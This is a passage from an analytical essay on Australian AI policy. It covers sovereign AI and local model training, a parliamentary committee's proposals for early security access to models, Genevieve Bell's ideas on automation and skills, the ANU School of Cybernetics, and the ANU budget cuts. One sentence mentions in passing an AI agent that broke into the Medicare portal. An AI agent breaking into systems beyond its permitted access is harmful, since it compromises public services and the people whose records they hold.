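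These are good reasons for running models in Australia, but not for training them there. A training run produces a set of weights, which the company can send anywhere. If a cable fails, the agency needs a copy of the finished model on local computers and permission to use it, and it could negotiate for both even if the model was trained overseas. A local data centre also doesn't remove Crozier's problem if the company can still switch the model off from California.

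The better argument for training models in Australia is that it would give the country bargaining power. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* calls data centres and local training the best way for Australia to shape its own future. Open Forum's *In search of sovereign AI capability* agrees that hosting is the country's greatest strength, provided the government sets the right conditions. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* describes a compromise in which Australia would negotiate access to American frontier models and manage its dependence on them.

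Once a company has spent billions on a building it can't move, it has reason to listen to the local government, but before it builds it can choose another country. Australia already faces that pressure over copyright. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department told the hearing that copyright law was the frontier companies' "key concern", and Information Age reported that the government was considering letting them train on copyrighted Australian material. Priestley argued that local training would give Australia more control over how creators are paid. She may be right, but the government would be giving up some existing copyright protection in the hope of bargaining for payment later.

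Local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee in October that this approach was not enough. They wanted the government to build domestic capability from the ground up and, according to Hendry (2026) in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, to bypass free trade agreements if necessary to buy from Australian companies. Some of these witnesses would presumably win the contracts. Still, government purchasing would give an Australian model a paying customer, which neither a data centre nor a research grant does.

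Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, with sovereign AI capability in its remit. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee's early advice to Albanese was that companies should have to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. The committee also wanted independent experts inside the leading companies to report safety findings and incidents.

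Of all the proposals, these come closest to answering Bell's question about scrutiny, but they would serve a different user. An intelligence agency would use early access to look for dangerous abilities and security flaws. That won't help an official who is buying software to assess welfare claims and needs to know whose records the maker trained it on.

The committee's final report came out in November with more than 40 recommendations. None is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported frontier training under conditions. It also wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. ATSE had objected to that kind of arrangement the year before. It argued that if global companies built and controlled all the important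 facilities, Australian researchers and agencies would still have restricted access, higher costs and little say over how the facilities were run, even with a reservation scheme.

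## Skills, work and the role of universities

A country gains little from early access to a foreign model if it has too few people who can examine it. Bell herself did more about this shortage than about any other part of AI policy, first through the 3A Institute and the School of Cybernetics, and then as head of a university that was cutting jobs.

### Automating judgement

In her March 2018 talk, Bell told public servants that for 250 years automation had mostly extended the human body, with machines that lifted, sorted and built things faster than people could. She said AI would extend thinking, and she expected trouble in handing tasks to computers, because someone would have to decide which tasks in each job to hand over and manage the boundary between the computer's work and the person's.

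Bell's history of automation oversimplifies, because offices had automated mental work for decades before AI, first with calculating machines and then with spreadsheets. But a spreadsheet only adds up a claimant's income, and an officer still decides whether to believe the claim. AI can now take over some of that judgement.

Bell expected AI to work best in the short term on tasks that were "data rich, rule heavy, stationary, homogeneous". These tasks have plenty of past examples, clear rules, fairly stable conditions and similar cases. Processing a standard form is one such task, unlike a social worker's home visit. Her own example was IBM's Watson system in cancer medicine. She noted that such work had been privileged because people spent years acquiring the knowledge for it. Humans would still manage the work, frame the questions and train the machines.

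By late 2026 this forecast had a mixed record. Data mattered, since language models learned from enormous amounts of text. Rules helped too, and AI became very good at programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. The other two conditions held up badly. The same chatbot can draft a eulogy and then fix a computer program, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal in June was not doing standardised, repetitive work. Watson was also an unlucky example, as IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Bell described the machine learning of 2018 well and was only talking about the short term, but anyone who used her list today to decide which jobs AI can't do would get many wrong.

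The handover problem has stayed more relevant. Junior claims staff who put their questions to Roxy, the Department of Human Services' digital assistant, save a senior officer's time. But as they talk to senior staff less often, the department has fewer new examples to train Roxy on. Some of these juniors will be the senior officers of 2030, and they also get less practice in following how an experienced person thinks.

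### The robot on the organisation chart

Someone had recently asked Bell where the robot would sit on the organisation chart, and whether it would be the boss, a subordinate or a colleague. She thought this was an excellent practical question and put it to her audience without answering it.

The answer matters because an organisation chart shows who is responsible for whose work. If a program drafts decisions for an officer, the officer needs enough time and authority to overrule it. If a program sets rosters and ranks staff, it is doing a manager's job, and the staff need a human manager who can hear complaints. The first of the ten guardrails, an accountability process, would have required organisations in high-risk settings to settle some of these questions.

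Bell was also uneasy about treating intelligent machines as objects at our command. Her reason was that societies have to regulate how they treat their most disenfranchised members, and one might argue that these machines would be among them. She didn't develop the idea, and it is little help to managers with practical tasks such as rostering staff.

### The shortage of trained people

Bell's last question in 2018 was how to train the workforce. She told officials that starting in primary school wasn't enough, because "you all need employees now", and that another four-year degree wouldn't be enough either. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 supported her point about degrees, because a student who started one in early 2019 would have been just finishing. She added that universities would be disrupted next, a prediction she liked to use to frighten her vice-chancellor, whom she succeeded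 less than six years later.

The 2023 report included an American estimate that in 19% of jobs, at least half the tasks were exposed to language models. Exposure does not necessarily mean job loss. If half of a worker's 40-hour week goes on exposed tasks and a model halves the time they take, the worker saves ten hours and still has 30 hours of work. An employer with four such workers could get more done or cut one position. The estimate does not show which option employers will choose, and as an American figure from March 2023, it is a poor guide to Australian jobs in late 2026.

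Bell and her co-authors treated the shortage of skilled workers as a key risk for Australia, and found that official classifications of occupations left out some of the new jobs. Governments use these classifications to count workers and plan training, so they can't easily measure a shortage in an occupation that isn't listed.

The report also repeated an American warning that technology companies were hiring away the people who teach AI at universities. Each lecturer who leaves might have trained dozens more specialists, so the shortage gets worse and the remaining lecturers become even more expensive to keep. Bell herself had moved from Intel to a university.

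### A new branch of engineering

Brian Schmidt, then ANU's vice-chancellor, recruited Bell. In a 2017 conference talk, recorded as Web Directions' *Artificial Intelligence*, she recalled that he wanted the university to build "national competency" and asked her to help reimagine engineering. She replied that they should build something new.

The result was the 3A Institute, which was meant to establish a new branch of engineering for managing AI safely, responsibly and sustainably as its use spread. The staff had planned three years of case studies before teaching a master's degree. According to the 3A Institute's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), Bell brought the degree forward because she expected the world to change significantly by 2021. The first 16 students started in February 2019, and the staff revised the curriculum as they taught it. Half the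 class ended up wanting to do PhDs.

Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie supported the first scholarships. Their staff also suggested topics for students and gave the institute industry contacts. This kept the course close to real systems, but it also meant that Microsoft, which was selling AI to the Australian government, was helping to pay for the education of people who might later scrutinise its products. There is no evidence that Microsoft used its position to soften the teaching.

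The degree is now the Master of Applied Cybernetics at the ANU School of Cybernetics. The school's *Master of Applied Cybernetics Application pack for study in 2026* described a year of full-time study in Canberra for about 12 to 20 students. Half the credit comes from a course in which students learn some basic Python and build cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that sense and act on the physical world, as a driverless car does. In another course they practise framing questions about a technology before solving problems with it, and in a third they follow real systems from planning through to maintenance. They also spend 140 hours with an outside organisation. Applicants don't need a first degree if they have enough professional experience.

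None of these courses is specifically about language models, the field in which the 2023 report found Australia weak. A graduate should be able to ask a supplier good questions about a model but would need other training to build one. The degree is therefore more useful for scrutinising imported systems, a concern of Bell's, than for building Australian ones.

The School's main programme also fits awkwardly with her 2018 warning that another degree wouldn't meet the need, since it is a degree, though a short one. If every class after the first had reached the 2026 limit of 20, the seven classes from 2019 to 2025 would have produced 136 graduates. That could be enough to put one person who thinks this way into each large federal agency, but it is far too few to staff those agencies.

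The short courses are closer to what she asked for. In *2025, Five Years in the Wild*, the ANU School of Cybernetics (2025) counted hundreds of participants that year, many of them public servants. The School had also started a workshop, My First LLM, which shows teachers, school students and officials how a language model works. A few days of training can't replace a year of study, but officials can fit it around their jobs, which is very hard to do with the master's.

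Professional recognition has come more slowly. Bell (2019) wrote in *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute* that her team was starting work on professional standards for the new field. ANU renewed the master's for another five years in 2025, but the School was still telling applicants for 2026 that the degree was not accredited, presumably because no professional body had approved it. Employers therefore have to judge each graduate individually.

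Grades may not help much with that. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an article in ANU's student newspaper Woroni, reported a whistleblower's figures showing that 91% of the grades awarded from 2019 to 2024 were high distinctions and that nobody had failed. The university told Woroni that small cohorts "often have higher grades". This is reasonable for a class chosen through competitive applications and interviews, but employers still learn very little from a mark that nearly everyone gets.

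Woroni also criticised the size of the School, which had 28 academic staff and 15 PhD students, and found that it had produced little research. Adding a full master's class would bring the total to 35 students, or 1.25 for each academic. This ratio overstates the problem because it excludes the hundreds of people in short courses, but the teaching is still expensive. Woroni reported scholarships of $50,000 each, which would have cost $800,000 for the first class alone.

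The PhD programme has only recently begun to produce graduates. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026) reports that one of the first two had already taken a research post at Cornell University in the United States, where he works on the design and governance of AI. This is only one case, but it shows how a country can pay to train a specialist and then lose them.

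### The case to public servants

Bell gave the Garran Oration in November 2021, when Australians had just seen many systems fail. In *After the Pandemic*, Bell (2021) observed that most people had never thought about how food reached the supermarket until it failed to arrive. She wanted public servants to learn to see such systems all the time, "not just when they are broken".

Bell stressed feedback more than any other concept. One of her examples of a system that embodies values was the rebate for telehealth, or medical appointments by phone and video. Suppose the rebate pays a doctor the same for a five-minute call as for a 20-minute one. Doctors make more short calls, the records then suggest that patients want short calls, and officials use those records to set the next rebate. An economist might notice the incentive and a data analyst the pattern in the records, but somebody has to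 connect the pattern to the incentive.

For this reason Bell wanted people from different disciplines and backgrounds to work together for long enough to change their minds. She called the resulting friction "productive discomfort". She also argued that the future would require kinds of training that weren't yet available, and called on government to "step in and step up".

Bell said she would not set out a detailed approach for government, and she did not specify how many staff departments should train or what work they should drop while those staff were away. The obvious place to send them was Bell's own school, which staff from some departments were already attending. The Policymaker's *How should policymakers think about the future?* described a significant proportion of the school's graduates as serving public servants.

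Training also has a limit that Bell didn't address in the oration. A well-trained official may know what to ask about a supplier's data, but the supplier can refuse to answer unless a contract or a law requires it to. Her graduates would be far more useful if Australia had passed something like the guardrails.

### As Vice-Chancellor

Bell's public statements about AI skills had less detail once she ran the whole university. She told a Senate committee in November 2024 that ANU was helping policymakers to "navigate the complexities of artificial intelligence", and that she had seen many of the senators' colleagues in her classrooms. Her *Opening Statement* contained nothing else about AI, and most of the rest was about the university and its finances (Bell, 2024).

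Bell discussed higher education and the role of technology in an interview for HEDx's *Where did AI come from and where is it taking us?* The School still advertised two or three special lectures a year from her. But as Vice-Chancellor, she is not known to have said how many AI specialists Australia needed or how its universities should train them.

The restructure announced on 3 October 2024 soon took priority. The morning after the announcement, in ABC Radio Canberra's *Genevieve Bell ABC Radio Interview Transcript* (2024), she said that ANU was spending about $1.5 billion a year and earning $1.3 billion. It had budgeted for extra students who didn't enrol and savings it didn't make. The university's council had told her to cut annual costs by $250 million, about a sixth of spending, by January 2026, including about $100 million from salaries. She told the Senate committee that ANU had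 run up almost $400 million in operating deficits since 2021, and that 25 of Australia's 39 public universities had reported deficits in 2023.

Critics later got support from the university's own auditors and accounts. The auditors found that the council had approved the savings without evidence that they were needed, according to Times Higher Education's *ANU council approved massive savings 'without evidence of need'* (2026), and the accounts showed a surplus of $117 million. The audit finding is more damaging than the surplus, which doesn't prove Bell wrong on its own. A university's accounts can include investment gains and gifts that it can't spend on wages, and some of the cuts had already taken effect. In November 2026, Times Higher Education's *ANU council 'dysfunction' sparked regulator's crackdown* (2026) reported an analysis that blamed the council's rubber-stamping of the plan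 on a "don't argue" culture, although Bell had told public servants in 2021 that good organisations make use of disagreement.

Bell said on the radio that ANU was "not cutting any educational programs", but a university can keep offering a degree and still lose much of what made it worth taking. In July 2025 ANU proposed to fold the School of Music into a larger school. Critics in ArtsHub's *Shock to bewilderment as ANU strips cultural legacies and denies creative futures* argued that such mergers would replace specialist training with something more general. The university later dropped the plan, according to Limelight's *ANU backflips on School of Music restructure*.

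Woroni also reported heavy cuts to the Australian National Dictionary Centre, which studies Australian English. Testing whether an imported language model can interpret Australian English would require that kind of expertise. Cybernetics, as Bell taught it, also depends on historians, artists and anthropologists arguing with engineers, so cuts to the humanities would reduce the expertise available to her own field.

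The School of Cybernetics had more protection. In its *FAQs* on the restructure, ANU expected the college that houses the School to meet its 2025 targets through unfilled vacancies, retirements and other departures. This is kinder than forced redundancy, but the university can't choose who goes. If the American warning in the 2023 report also applies in Canberra, the people most likely to leave are the AI teachers whom companies most want to hire.
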